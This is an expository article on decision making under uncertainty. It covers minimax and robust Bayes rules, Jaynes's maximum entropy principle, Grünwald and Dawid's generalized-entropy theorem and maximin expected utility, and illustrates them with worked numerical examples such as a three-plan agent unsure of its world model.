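# Maximum generalized entropy and minimax rules for agents that are unsure of their world model or objective

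## Choosing an act when the probabilities are not known

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on facts it does not know. In the standard Bayesian theory, the agent assigns one probability to each possibility and takes the act with the smallest average loss. An agent that cannot settle on one probability distribution can use a minimax rule, which considers every distribution the agent regards as possible and picks the act whose average loss is smallest in the worst case among them. The maximum entropy principle instead selects a single distribution, the one that adds the fewest assumptions to what the agent knows. Minimax rules developed in statistics and the maximum entropy principle in physics. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, showed that the two lead to the same act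 for a wide class of decision problems, provided that the measure of entropy is derived from the agent's losses.

### Expected loss and the Bayes act

An agent picks an act a, the state of the world x then comes to light, and the agent suffers a loss L(x, a), a number for how bad that act is in that state. (Economists usually work with utility, which is the negative of loss.) If the state follows a probability distribution P, the expected loss of the act is the average of its losses, each weighted by the probability of its state:

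L(P, a) = Σ P(x) L(x, a), summed over all states x.

A Bayes act against P is an act with the smallest expected loss under P. The agent may also randomize, for instance by tossing a coin between two acts, and its expected loss is then the average of the two acts' expected losses. Randomizing never beats a Bayes act when P is known, but it can help when P is unknown.

Suppose an agent has three plans and a model of the world that is wrong with probability p and otherwise right. The bold plan works perfectly if the model is right and fails badly if it is wrong. The cautious plan doesn't use the model, so its loss is the same either way.

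| Plan | Loss if the model is right | Loss if the model is wrong | Expected loss | Expected loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 2 + 3p | 2.3 |
| Bold | 0 | 20 | 20p | 2.0 |

The agent's best guess is p = 0.1, so the Bayes act is the bold plan. The bold and middle plans tie when 20p = 2 + 3p, which gives p = 2/17, or about 0.118. Above that point the middle plan is better. The middle and cautious plans tie when 2 + 3p = 4, which gives p = 2/3, and above that point the cautious plan is better.

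The choice of the bold plan depends on a small difference in p. Suppose the figure of 0.1 comes from 20 comparable cases, in two of which the model was wrong. The usual exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, with the switch-over at 0.118 well inside it. The agent would need roughly 1,100 cases to place p reliably on one side of that point. The two possible mistakes also differ in size. Taking the middle plan when p is 0.1 gives an expected loss 0.3 higher than the best plan's, while taking the bold plan when p is 0.3 gives one 3.1 higher. The Bayesian calculation at p = 0.1 takes none of this into account, because it treats an estimate from 20 cases the same as one from 20,000.

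### How an agent comes to hold a set of distributions

Alternatively, the agent can keep all the distributions that it cannot rule out. This set is usually written Γ and is also called a credal set or an ambiguity set. In the example, Γ might contain every distribution with p between 0.01 and 0.32.

Scarce data is the most familiar reason for holding a set of distributions instead of one. The classic illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses it to introduce the subject. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and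 the second requires the same of yellow, yet the two must add up to 2/3. A set in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 fits both preferences if people compare bets by their lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

People disagree about whether such preferences are reasonable. They violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which the ranking of two bets should not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same. Formenti defends such preferences, at least when the stakes are high, drawing on Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's argument that choosing a probability distribution is arbitrary, even if the result is coherent, when neither a record of frequencies nor a symmetry of the situation supports it. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a similar view. In a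 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, he insists that an agent can decline to name a number without being confused about its own beliefs, since it may have clearly judged that on the evidence a number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

With Ellsberg's urn the agent at least knows that the truth lies somewhere in the set, but often an agent does not know even that. Formenti follows earlier work in distinguishing risk, where the agent trusts one distribution, from ambiguity, where it trusts that the truth is in Γ, and from misspecification, where the truth may lie outside Γ. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) question the common assumption in formal decision problems that the right model is among those the agent has thought of, because models are simplifications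 by design. Their criterion lets the agent also consider distributions outside its set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. The three-plan example more crudely puts everything the model leaves out into one state, "wrong", with one column of losses. This works only if the agent can put some limit on how bad an unforeseen situation would be, and the figure of 20 for the bold plan is itself a guess at that limit.

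An agent may also be unsure of its objective. Suppose a courier is told to deliver faster, but not how many broken parcels the extra speed is worth. Several loss functions L₁, L₂ and so on are consistent with these instructions. We can include this uncertainty in the state by making each state a pair (x, k), where x is how the world is and k is which loss function the employer meant. The loss of an act a is then L_k(x, a), Γ holds distributions over such pairs, and the same mathematics applies. However, the courier learns nothing about k by watching the roads, so Γ may never narrow with respect to k. The losses also need a common scale. Doubling every number in L₂ does not change the preferences it represents, but it can change which objective gives the worst case, and therefore which act is chosen. The three-plan table can also be read this way, with the bold plan doing best by the stated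 objective and worst by the intended one.

### Wald's game against Nature

Once the agent holds a set Γ of distributions, "smallest expected loss" no longer singles out an act, because each act has an expected loss under every member of Γ. The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed minimizing the maximum risk, where risk means expected loss. This principle appears in his 1939 paper, his first on statistical decision theory, the field he founded. How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. Wald named the principle in the title of Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. In Wald (1949), *Statistical Decision Functions*, the link with games is explicit. He extended the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, and used it to prove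 that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions.

The players are the agent and "Nature", a figurative name for whatever determines the state. The agent finds the worst loss for each act over all states, then takes the act whose worst loss is smallest. In the three-plan example the worst losses are 4, 5 and 20, so Wald's rule selects the cautious plan.

Accounts of the game differ on the order of moves. In Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, the agent moves first and Nature responds with the worst state for that act. Grünwald and Dawid have both sides move at once, so Nature's choice does not depend on the agent's act, and they let the agent randomize. In one of Sniedovich's examples, the first act has payoffs of 2 and 3 in the two states, and the second has payoffs of 4 and 1. An agent that must choose a single act can guarantee itself at most 2, by choosing the first. An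 agent that chooses the first act with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4 has an expected payoff of 2.5 in either state. This gain requires that the state not depend on the outcome of the draw, which is a safe assumption if the state is the weather but a poor one if an opponent can choose the state after seeing the agent's act.

Wald's rule in this form uses no probabilities. With a set Γ of distributions, it becomes the robust Bayes rule, or Γ-minimax, which chooses the act, randomized if necessary, whose largest expected loss over Γ is smallest. If Γ contains every distribution, this is Wald's rule again, because an act's largest expected loss is then its largest possible loss. If Γ contains a single distribution, the rule picks the Bayes act. Between these extremes, the rule's choice depends on how large the agent makes Γ, and so does the strength of the old objection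 that minimax rules are too pessimistic.

### Jaynes and the least committal distribution

The physicist Edwin Jaynes drew a different conclusion from Wald's theory in *Prior Probabilities* (1968): only prior probabilities, those an agent holds before it sees new data, give a rational basis for choosing among admissible acts. An act is admissible if no other act does at least as well in every state and better in some, and all three plans in the example are admissible. The theory still lacked a principle for setting the priors. Jaynes wanted them to be impersonal, so that two people with the same information would assign the same probabilities.

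The method starts from what Jaynes called testable information. Information is testable if there is a procedure for determining whether any given distribution agrees with it. For example, "the quantity is below 6" is testable. Jaynes's example of untestable information is the report that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. Testable information defines a set Γ of distributions. Jaynes selected the distribution in Γ with the greatest entropy, whereas Wald would guard against every distribution in the set.

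The Shannon entropy of a distribution P, named after the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, is

−Σ P(x) ln P(x), summed over all states x.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one state is certain and greatest when all states are equally probable. The agent's best guess puts 0.9 on "right" and 0.1 on "wrong", so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. An even split has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

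Jaynes's best-known illustration is a die that has been thrown a great many times. We are told only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5, and we must assign a probability to each face on the next throw. A die that shows only fours and fives, half the time each, would fit the report, but choosing it assumes a great deal that was not reported. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, while the largest entropy the constraint allows is 1.61 nats. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) tabulates the distribution that reaches this maximum, which gives the faces from one to six probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it. Maximizing entropy under a constraint on an average always produces this exponential pattern.

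A related quantity measures how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, of P from Q is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. If the agent's best guess Q has p = 0.1 and a rival distribution P has p = 0.2, the divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.037, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Over a finite number of states, maximizing Shannon entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013) uses this form to express the norm that an agent's beliefs should be no more extreme than its evidence demands.

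Jaynes's principle has drawn steady criticism, and van Enk works out some of it numerically. A more orthodox Bayesian would start with a prior distribution over the die's true chances and update it on the reported average. With a uniform prior and a very long run of throws, van Enk gets 0.342 for the six, close to Jaynes's figure, but with a standard deviation of 0.196. That standard deviation shows how little the average reveals, and Jaynes's method does not provide one. The two methods differ more when the reported average is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives every face 1/6, while updating gives 0.141 for a one or a six and 0.193 for a three or a four. Jaynes's answer also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In the three-plan example, with nothing known about p, Shannon entropy is greatest at p = 1/2. If the agent splits "wrong" into two separate ways of being wrong, maximum entropy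 gives each of the three states 1/3, and p rises to 2/3, where the cautious plan is exactly as good as the middle one.

Even if the two states are kept as they are, the methods lead to different choices in the example. An agent that trusts its best guess of 0.1 takes the bold plan. An agent that disregards the guess and follows Jaynes to p = 1/2 faces expected losses of 4, 3.5 and 10, so it takes the middle plan. If it follows Wald instead, it takes the cautious plan, and would still do so if the bold plan's loss under a wrong model fell from 20 to 4.1. Trusting the guess leaves the agent unprotected if the guess is wrong. Wald's rule, applied to every possible p, protects it fully but ignores the evidence that the model is usually right. Is there a principled rule that makes such an agent cautious to the right degree?

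## Maximum generalized entropy as a minimax rule

In the three-plan example, an agent that knows nothing about p takes the middle plan if it follows Jaynes and the cautious plan if it follows Wald. The two rules disagree because Shannon entropy ignores losses. Its maximum stays at p = 1/2 whether the bold plan loses 20 or 20,000 under a wrong model. Grünwald and Dawid replace Shannon entropy with an entropy calculated from the agent's losses. The robust Bayes act is a best response to the distribution in Γ that maximizes this entropy, provided that Γ and the losses meet fairly mild conditions.

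### An entropy for each loss function

The generalized entropy of a distribution P is the smallest expected loss that any act can reach when the state follows P:

H(P) = inf L(P, a), over all acts a.

The infimum (inf) is the minimum expected loss over all acts if there is one, and otherwise the greatest lower bound on their expected losses. If P has a Bayes act, H(P) is that act's expected loss. H therefore measures how badly an agent still expects to do when it knows P but not the state. Statisticians had used functions of this kind to measure uncertainty since the 1960s.

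Under logarithmic loss, the act is a forecast, a distribution Q over the states, and the loss when x occurs is −ln Q(x). A forecaster that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1 loses nothing, and one that gave it 0 loses infinitely much. The expected loss under P splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + KL(P, Q).

Only the KL divergence depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The best forecast is therefore P, and H(P) is the Shannon entropy.

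The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and a forecast that was certain of the actual outcome. When x occurs, this comes to 1 − 2Q(x) + Σ Q(y)², with the sum over all states y. Its expected value under P is

1 − Σ P(x)² + Σ (P(x) − Q(x))².

Again, the best forecast is P, so the entropy is 1 − Σ P(x)². Under zero-one loss, the agent guesses the state and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Its best guess is the most probable state, so the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. Under squared error, the state is a number and the agent chooses an estimate a. The expected loss is the variance of P plus the squared distance between a and the mean, so the best estimate is the mean and the entropy is the variance.

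| Loss function | Act | Bayes act against P | H(P) | H at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A forecast | P | −Σ P(x) ln P(x) | 0.325 |
| Brier score | A forecast | P | 1 − Σ P(x)² | 0.18 |
| Zero-one | A guess | The most probable state | 1 − largest P(x) | 0.1 |
| Squared error ("right" = 0, "wrong" = 1) | A number | The mean | Variance | 0.09 |
| Three plans | A plan | Depends on p | min(4, 2 + 3p, 20p) | 2.0 |

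For the three plans, H rises steeply from 0 at p = 0 to 2.35 at p = 2/17, then more slowly to 4 at p = 2/3, and stays at 4 after that. At p = 1 the agent knows that its model is wrong, yet H is at its maximum. Shannon entropy measures only uncertainty about the state, while H also includes the loss that the agent cannot avoid even when it knows the state.

The expected loss of any single act, plotted against p, is a straight line, and H at each p is the height of the lowest line. This makes H concave, so its graph can bend downwards but never upwards. Free information therefore never raises the agent's expected loss. If the agent at p = 0.1 could learn whether its model was right before choosing, it would take the bold plan in one case and the cautious plan in the other. Its expected loss would fall from 2.0 to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the value of the information is 1.6.

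Conversely, under some regularity conditions, any concave function of P is the generalized entropy of some decision problem, so choosing an entropy amounts to choosing a loss function. Grünwald and Dawid construct this problem from the function's tangents. The act is a forecast Q, and its expected loss under P is the height at P of the tangent plane that touches the function at Q. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so the best forecast is P, and its expected loss is the function's value at P.

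### Why the maximum entropy forecast is robust under logarithmic loss

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, gave the maximum entropy principle a game-theoretic basis a quarter of a century before Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses. The proof is short when the agent's information is an average, as with Jaynes's die. Let Γ contain every distribution under which some quantity t(x) has the expected value τ. Then, apart from some extreme values of τ, Γ contains a distribution with the exponential pattern

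P*(x) = exp(α₀ + α t(x)).

An agent that forecasts P* loses −α₀ − α t(x) when x occurs. This loss is a linear function of t(x), so its expected value depends only on the expected value of t, which is τ throughout Γ:

L(P, P*) = −α₀ − ατ for every P in Γ.

Statisticians call an act with this property an equalizer. The constant on the right must be H(P*), because P* belongs to Γ and the act's expected loss under P* is H(P*).

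It follows that P* has the greatest entropy in Γ. For any other member P, H(P) is the smallest expected loss under P, so it is at most the expected loss of forecasting P*, which is H(P*). P* is also the robust Bayes forecast. When the true distribution is P*, any other forecast Q has an expected loss of at least H(P*), so the worst-case expected loss of Q over Γ is no lower than that of P*, which is H(P*).

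For the die with an average of 4.5, the maximum entropy forecast loses 2.91 nats if a one comes up and about 0.37 less for each additional pip, down to 1.06 for a six. Its average loss is 1.61 if the die shows only fours and fives, half the time each, and the same if it shows only threes and sixes, half the time each. An agent that assumed the die shows only fours and fives, and gave each a probability of one half, would lose only 0.69 if it was right, but its loss would be infinite if a six came up. The agent can forecast any distribution, inside Γ or outside it, and the proof shows that the most robust forecast lies inside.

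Logarithmic loss is sometimes the agent's actual loss. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) study a "Code Length Game", in which an observer must choose a code for messages from a source it knows only partly. A code that uses k bits for a message corresponds to a forecast that gives the message a probability of 2 to the power −k, so the number of bits is the logarithmic loss in different units. Harremoës and Topsøe regard the equilibrium of this game as more basic than the maximum entropy principle. A gambler also faces logarithmic loss if he repeatedly divides all his capital among the possible outcomes at fixed odds. If he placed a share Q(x) on the actual outcome x, the logarithm of his capital changes by ln Q(x) plus an amount he cannot influence.

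### The general theorem

For other losses, we return to the game in which the agent picks an act, randomized if it likes, while Nature picks a distribution from Γ. A pair (P*, a*) is a saddle point if neither side gains by changing its choice alone:

L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every act a, and
L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) for every P in Γ.

Suppose that a saddle point (P*, a*) exists with finite expected loss V. No act has a lower expected loss than a* under P*, so a* is a Bayes act against P* and V = H(P*). Any other distribution P in Γ has H(P) ≤ L(P, a*) ≤ V, so P* maximizes the generalized entropy over Γ. Any other act has an expected loss of at least V under P*, so its worst case over Γ is at least V. The worst case for a* is V, so a* is robust Bayes. In the proof for logarithmic loss, the inequality L(P, a*) ≤ V followed from the equalizer property, which makes it an equality for every P in Γ.

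The argument fails if there is no saddle point. The largest entropy in Γ is the loss that Nature can force on an agent that knows P before it acts. The smallest worst-case loss is what the agent can guarantee without knowing P. Not knowing P can never help the agent, so the second number is at least as large as the first, but it may be larger. For a finite number of states, Grünwald and Dawid prove that the numbers coincide, and that some distribution in Γ reaches the maximum entropy, if

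- the losses are bounded;
- Γ is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members;
- Γ is closed, which means that it contains its own limits (p ≤ 0.4 defines a closed set, and p < 0.4 does not).

If the set of acts is also finite, a robust Bayes act always exists. This result is a variant of von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

With only two states, a graph of H against p shows why the theorem holds. Γ is an interval, and H is a concave curve over it. If the curve peaks inside the interval, either the expected loss of one act is flat there, or the rising expected loss of one act crosses the falling expected loss of another at the peak. In the second case, the agent can mix the two acts so that their slopes cancel. Either way, it has an act whose expected loss equals the peak value for every p. If H is still rising at the upper end of the interval, the best act there has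 an expected loss that rises with p, so its worst case is also at that end. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

Logarithmic loss is unbounded, so it needs separate theorems. These require, for example, that H be smooth near P*, or that the agent's best response change continuously with P.

The proof also works when Γ is not a set of probability distributions. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, extend it to density matrices, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. Physicists use them to describe quantum systems. In machine learning, if each of n items has a similarity of 1 with itself, the table of similarities between the items has the same form once it is divided by n. The von Neumann entropy of a density matrix is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. Their proof requires the two players' sets of choices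 to be convex and compact, and the loss to be continuous, linear in Nature's choice (up to a constant) and convex in the agent's. They exclude matrices with eigenvalues very close to zero, where logarithmic loss would become infinite.

Wu and Farnia use the result to fill gaps in similarity tables. With two items whose similarity k is unknown, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2, and the entropy is greatest at k = 0, so the method sets k to 0 when there is no evidence of similarity. In a larger table, the known entries limit the possible values of the missing ones.

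### One known mean, four loss functions

Grünwald and Dawid work through a case with three possible outcomes, −1, 0 and 1, where the agent knows only the mean. If the mean is 0.4 and −1 has probability r, then 1 must have probability 0.4 + r and 0 must have probability 0.6 − 2r. The set Γ is therefore a line segment with r between 0 and 0.3, and we can find each maximum by varying r.

| Loss function | P* for −1, 0 and 1 | H(P*) | Robust Bayes act |
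|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 | 0.975 | Forecast P* |
| Brier score | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.587 | Forecast P* |
| Zero-one | 0.067, 0.467, 0.467 | 0.533 | Guess 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 |
| Squared error | 0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.84 | Estimate 0.4 |

The agent has the same information in every row, but P* differs from row to row. Logarithmic loss gives the exponential pattern, with each probability about 1.9 times the one before it. Under the Brier score, the probabilities rise in equal steps of 0.2. Under zero-one loss, Nature makes the most probable outcome as improbable as the constraint allows, which happens when 0 and 1 are equally likely. Under squared error, Nature makes the variance as large as possible by putting all of the probability on the two extreme outcomes. The outcome 0 then has probability zero, although the agent's information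 doesn't rule it out.

The zero-one case also shows why the agent may need to randomize. Always guessing 1 has an error rate of 0.6 − r, which is 0.6 in the worst case, and always guessing 0 can be wrong every time. The mixture in the table is wrong with probability 1 if the outcome is −1, 2/3 if it is 0 and 1/3 if it is 1. These probabilities are linear in the outcome, so the overall error rate depends only on the mean and is 2/3 − 0.4/3 = 0.533 for every distribution in Γ. An agent that maximized Shannon entropy would get the first row of the table, where 1 is the most probable outcome, and would always guess 1. Its worst-case error rate would be 0.6, because Shannon entropy belongs to a different loss function.

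A robust act does not have to be an equalizer. If the mean is 0.8, equally spaced probabilities would make the probability of −1 negative, so the maximum of the Brier entropy is at the end of the segment, (0, 0.2, 0.8). Forecasting this distribution has an expected loss of 0.32 if it is the true one, but only 0.24 if the true distribution is (0.1, 0, 0.9), which has the same mean. The forecast is still robust because no distribution in Γ gives it an expected loss above 0.32.

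### The robust plan among the three

Suppose the agent knows that p lies between 0.05 and 0.4. The entropy min(4, 2 + 3p, 20p) increases with p throughout this interval, so P* has p = 0.4. At p = 0.4, the cautious, middle and bold plans have expected losses of 4, 3.2 and 8, so the middle plan is the only Bayes act. It is also the robust act, because its expected loss, 2 + 3p, never exceeds 3.2 in the interval.

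The agent could estimate from 20 comparable cases that p lies between 0.01 and 0.32. For this interval, the minimax rule again chooses the middle plan, with a worst expected loss of 2.96. If the best guess of 0.1 is correct, the middle plan's expected loss is 0.3 higher than the bold plan's. But if p is 0.32, the bold plan's expected loss is 6.4, more than twice the middle plan's worst.

If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest entropy is 4 and the cautious plan is robust, as it is under Wald's rule. Every p from 2/3 to 1 reaches this maximum, including p = 1, where the agent has no uncertainty. In this example a higher p never makes a plan better, so the worst case is always the upper end of the interval, and the lower end doesn't affect the choice. The robust act is the bold plan if the upper end is below 2/17, the middle plan if it is between 2/17 and 2/3, and the cautious plan if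 it is higher. The agent's degree of caution therefore depends on the highest p it can't rule out, which it must settle before the theorem applies.

### When maximizing entropy is not enough

Finding P* does not always determine which act to choose. If the agent maximizes H over all p and happens to stop at p = 2/3, the middle and cautious plans are both Bayes acts, but the middle plan can lose 5, so only the cautious plan is robust. An extreme case is guessing the side of a coin of unknown bias under zero-one loss. Entropy is greatest for a fair coin, against which every way of guessing is equally good, but only guessing each side with probability 1/2 is robust. Grünwald and Dawid concede that the entropy maximum does not help find the robust act in this problem.

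Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, identify when this problem arises. They extend the theorem to prediction, where the agent observes some features before it predicts an outcome, and prove a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every Bayes rule against the entropy maximizer is robust, provided the best response changes continuously with the distribution. Zero-one loss violates this condition because the best guess jumps from one outcome to another when their probabilities cross. The weak version covers zero-one loss but guarantees only that at least one Bayes rule against the entropy maximizer is robust.

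Some familiar statistical methods are robust Bayes acts in this setting. Farnia and Tse's Γ contains the distributions that match the data in how the features are distributed and in how they vary with the outcome on average. Under squared error, the robust Bayes act is ordinary least-squares regression, and under logarithmic loss it is logistic regression. Under zero-one loss, it is a new classifier, the "maximum entropy machine", which partly randomizes its predictions. Maximizing a concave entropy over this Γ is also tractable, whereas finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a sample is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for it.

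The result can fail when Γ is not convex. Suppose the agent must forecast whether it will rain, and it knows that the chance is either 0.2 or 0.9. For two outcomes the Brier entropy is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at 0.2 and 0.18 at 0.9, so the maximum entropy forecast is 0.2. If the chance is really 0.9, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.18 + 2 × 0.7² = 1.16. The robust forecast is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.5 in both cases.

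The remedy is to add all mixtures to the set, so that it runs from 0.2 to 0.9. This leaves the worst case of every forecast unchanged, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its parts. The entropy maximum moves to 0.5, which is the minimax forecast. However, the agent then knows that P* is not the true distribution.

The entropy also depends on a base measure, which is a way of measuring the space of outcomes. For a continuous quantity, logarithmic loss uses densities, and a density is always relative to a base measure. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) includes the base measure M in the definition of the loss, as −ln(P(x)/M(x)). The base measure can also be chosen when the number of outcomes is finite. The first row of the table above treats −1, 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. If 0 can come about in two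 ways and the others in only one, a base measure of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 may be more natural. With the mean still at 0.4, the maximum entropy distribution is then (0.09, 0.42, 0.49), which raises the probability of 0 from 0.292 to 0.42.

Both answers are the base multiplied by an exponential factor and rescaled. Bayesian updating has the same form, with the prior as the base. *The concentration game* (2026) proves that such a posterior is closer to the prior, in KL divergence, than any other distribution with the same average score.

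Changing the baseline adds an amount to the loss that depends on the state but not on the act. This never affects a Bayes act, but it can affect the robust one. Suppose the agent's employer absorbs whatever the middle plan would have lost and charges the agent only for the difference. The losses under a right and a wrong model become 2 and −1 for the cautious plan, 0 and 0 for the middle plan, and −2 and 15 for the bold plan. At any given p, all three expected losses fall by the same amount, so the plans keep their order. The new entropy, min(2 − 3p, 0, 17p − 2), is greatest between p = 2/17 and p = 2/3, and the robust act over all p is now the middle plan instead of the cautious one. Minimax regret makes the same kind of change, with the smallest possible loss in each state as the baseline. An agent that uses the robust Bayes rule therefore needs to know how bad one state is compared with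 another, while a Bayesian agent does not.

### Whether the theorem justifies either principle

Grünwald and Dawid describe their position as philosophically neutral. Anyone who already accepts the minimax principle can take their theorem as a reason to maximize generalized entropy, but Grünwald and Dawid note that minimax methods have their own problems. They also accept that some known faults of the maximum entropy principle, such as its conflict with Bayesian updating, carry over to the general case.

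The theorem also weakens the usual interpretation of maximum entropy. Jaynes wanted two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities. In the example with a known mean, the same information led to four different distributions because the losses differed. P* is the distribution the agent should prepare for, given its loss function, and we cannot interpret it as the agent's belief about the state.

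*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* offers a way back to a single entropy. It concerns a person who must settle on degrees of belief before knowing which decisions will depend on them, and who therefore needs a default loss function. The paper sets four conditions for one:

- Full belief in a true proposition costs nothing.
- The loss grows as belief in a true proposition falls.
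- The loss depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition.
- Losses on unrelated subjects add up.

Degrees of belief in independent propositions multiply, so the last condition requires a loss function f with f(bc) = f(b) + f(c). Together with the other conditions, this leaves only logarithmic loss, up to a constant factor.

The paper also derives from the minimax principle, rather than assumes, that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A person who minimizes the worst-case expected loss over all propositions will have beliefs that form a probability distribution, fit the evidence, and maximize a form of entropy. That form depends on the weight given to each way of dividing up the possibilities, and different weights can select different distributions. To single out Shannon entropy, the paper also requires that beliefs not depend on the language used to express them.

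The third condition is open to dispute. It excludes the Brier score, which also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. An agent that knows its losses, like the one with three plans, does not need a default.

Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, accepts that the entropy varies with the person. For a single proposition, Babic calls a degree of belief risk-free if the loss in accuracy is the same whether the proposition is true or false. This risk-free point is an equalizer in Grünwald and Dawid's sense. It is 1/2 if the person minds both kinds of error equally, and 0.42 in one of Babic's examples where the person does not. The risk of any other degree of belief is the area between the two loss curves from the risk-free point to that degree, which equals the amount by which the generalized entropy there falls short of its maximum. On this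 view, an even split is one of many neutral starting points, and choosing it involves a judgement about which errors matter.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant applied worst-case scoring to logic in 2014. A theory such as standard set theory leaves some sentences undecided, which means they are true in some models of the theory (structures that satisfy its axioms) and false in others. Garrabrant gave every sentence a weight. He then scored an assignment of probabilities in each model by the weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the sentences true in that model. He proposed adopting the assignment whose lowest score over all models is highest. He proved that exactly one such assignment exists and that it obeys the laws of probability, although the definition does not require this.

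Suppose exactly one of three sentences A, B and C is true, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Garrabrant's method gives A a probability of 0.397, which makes the score the same whichever sentence is true. He conjectured that the score is also equal across models in infinite languages. Abram Demski's rival method, which builds a theory by adding random sentences that are consistent with the earlier ones, gives A a probability of 0.375. When Garrabrant republished his proposal more than a year later, he wrote that he did not consider it nearly as good as Demski's and was presenting it for its interesting properties.

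## Maximin expected utility and the charge of pessimism

Grünwald and Dawid's theorem gives an agent no reason to accept the minimax rule. Economists offered one in the 1980s by deriving the rule from axioms about preference. In their version, which is stated in utilities and called maximin expected utility, the agent chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over Γ is highest. The usual complaint is that this rule is too pessimistic, but much of the criticism concerns Wald's more pessimistic rule, which compares the acts' worst outcomes instead of their lowest expected utilities.

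### Ellsberg's urn in numbers

The two rules rank bets differently on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose a bet has a utility of 90 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Since there are 90 balls, its expected utility is the number of balls that win it. Let b be the number of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 60.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest | If b = 30 |
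|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Black | b | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Red or yellow | 90 − b | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Maximin expected utility compares each bet's lowest expected utility, so it reproduces the usual preferences for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". A rule that compares worst outcomes cannot explain these choices, because all four bets can lose. An agent that expects as many black balls as yellow ones compares the values in the last column and is indifferent within each pair.

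Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, says that many people in such situations act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". They treat bad outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. When Ellsberg tested Savage, Savage made choices that broke his own axioms, and on reflection he stood by those choices.

Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over Γ. If the best estimate is b = 30 and the lowest value gets a weight of 3/4, black scores 7.5 and "red or yellow" scores 37.5, while the other two bets still score 30 and 60. Any positive weight on the lowest value produces the usual preferences. Maximin gives the same four scores on a smaller set, in which the expected number of black balls runs from 7.5 to 52.5. A less cautious agent can therefore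 keep the maximin rule and use a smaller Γ.

### The axioms

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published their axioms for the rule in 1989. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, restate them. An act in this setting gives the agent a lottery with known probabilities in each state, so two acts can be combined state by state, as if by tossing a weighted coin. Apart from a technical condition that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, the axioms are:

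- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- If one act is at least as good as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much.
- Preferences do not jump when the proportions of a mixture change slightly.
- Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
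- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either one.

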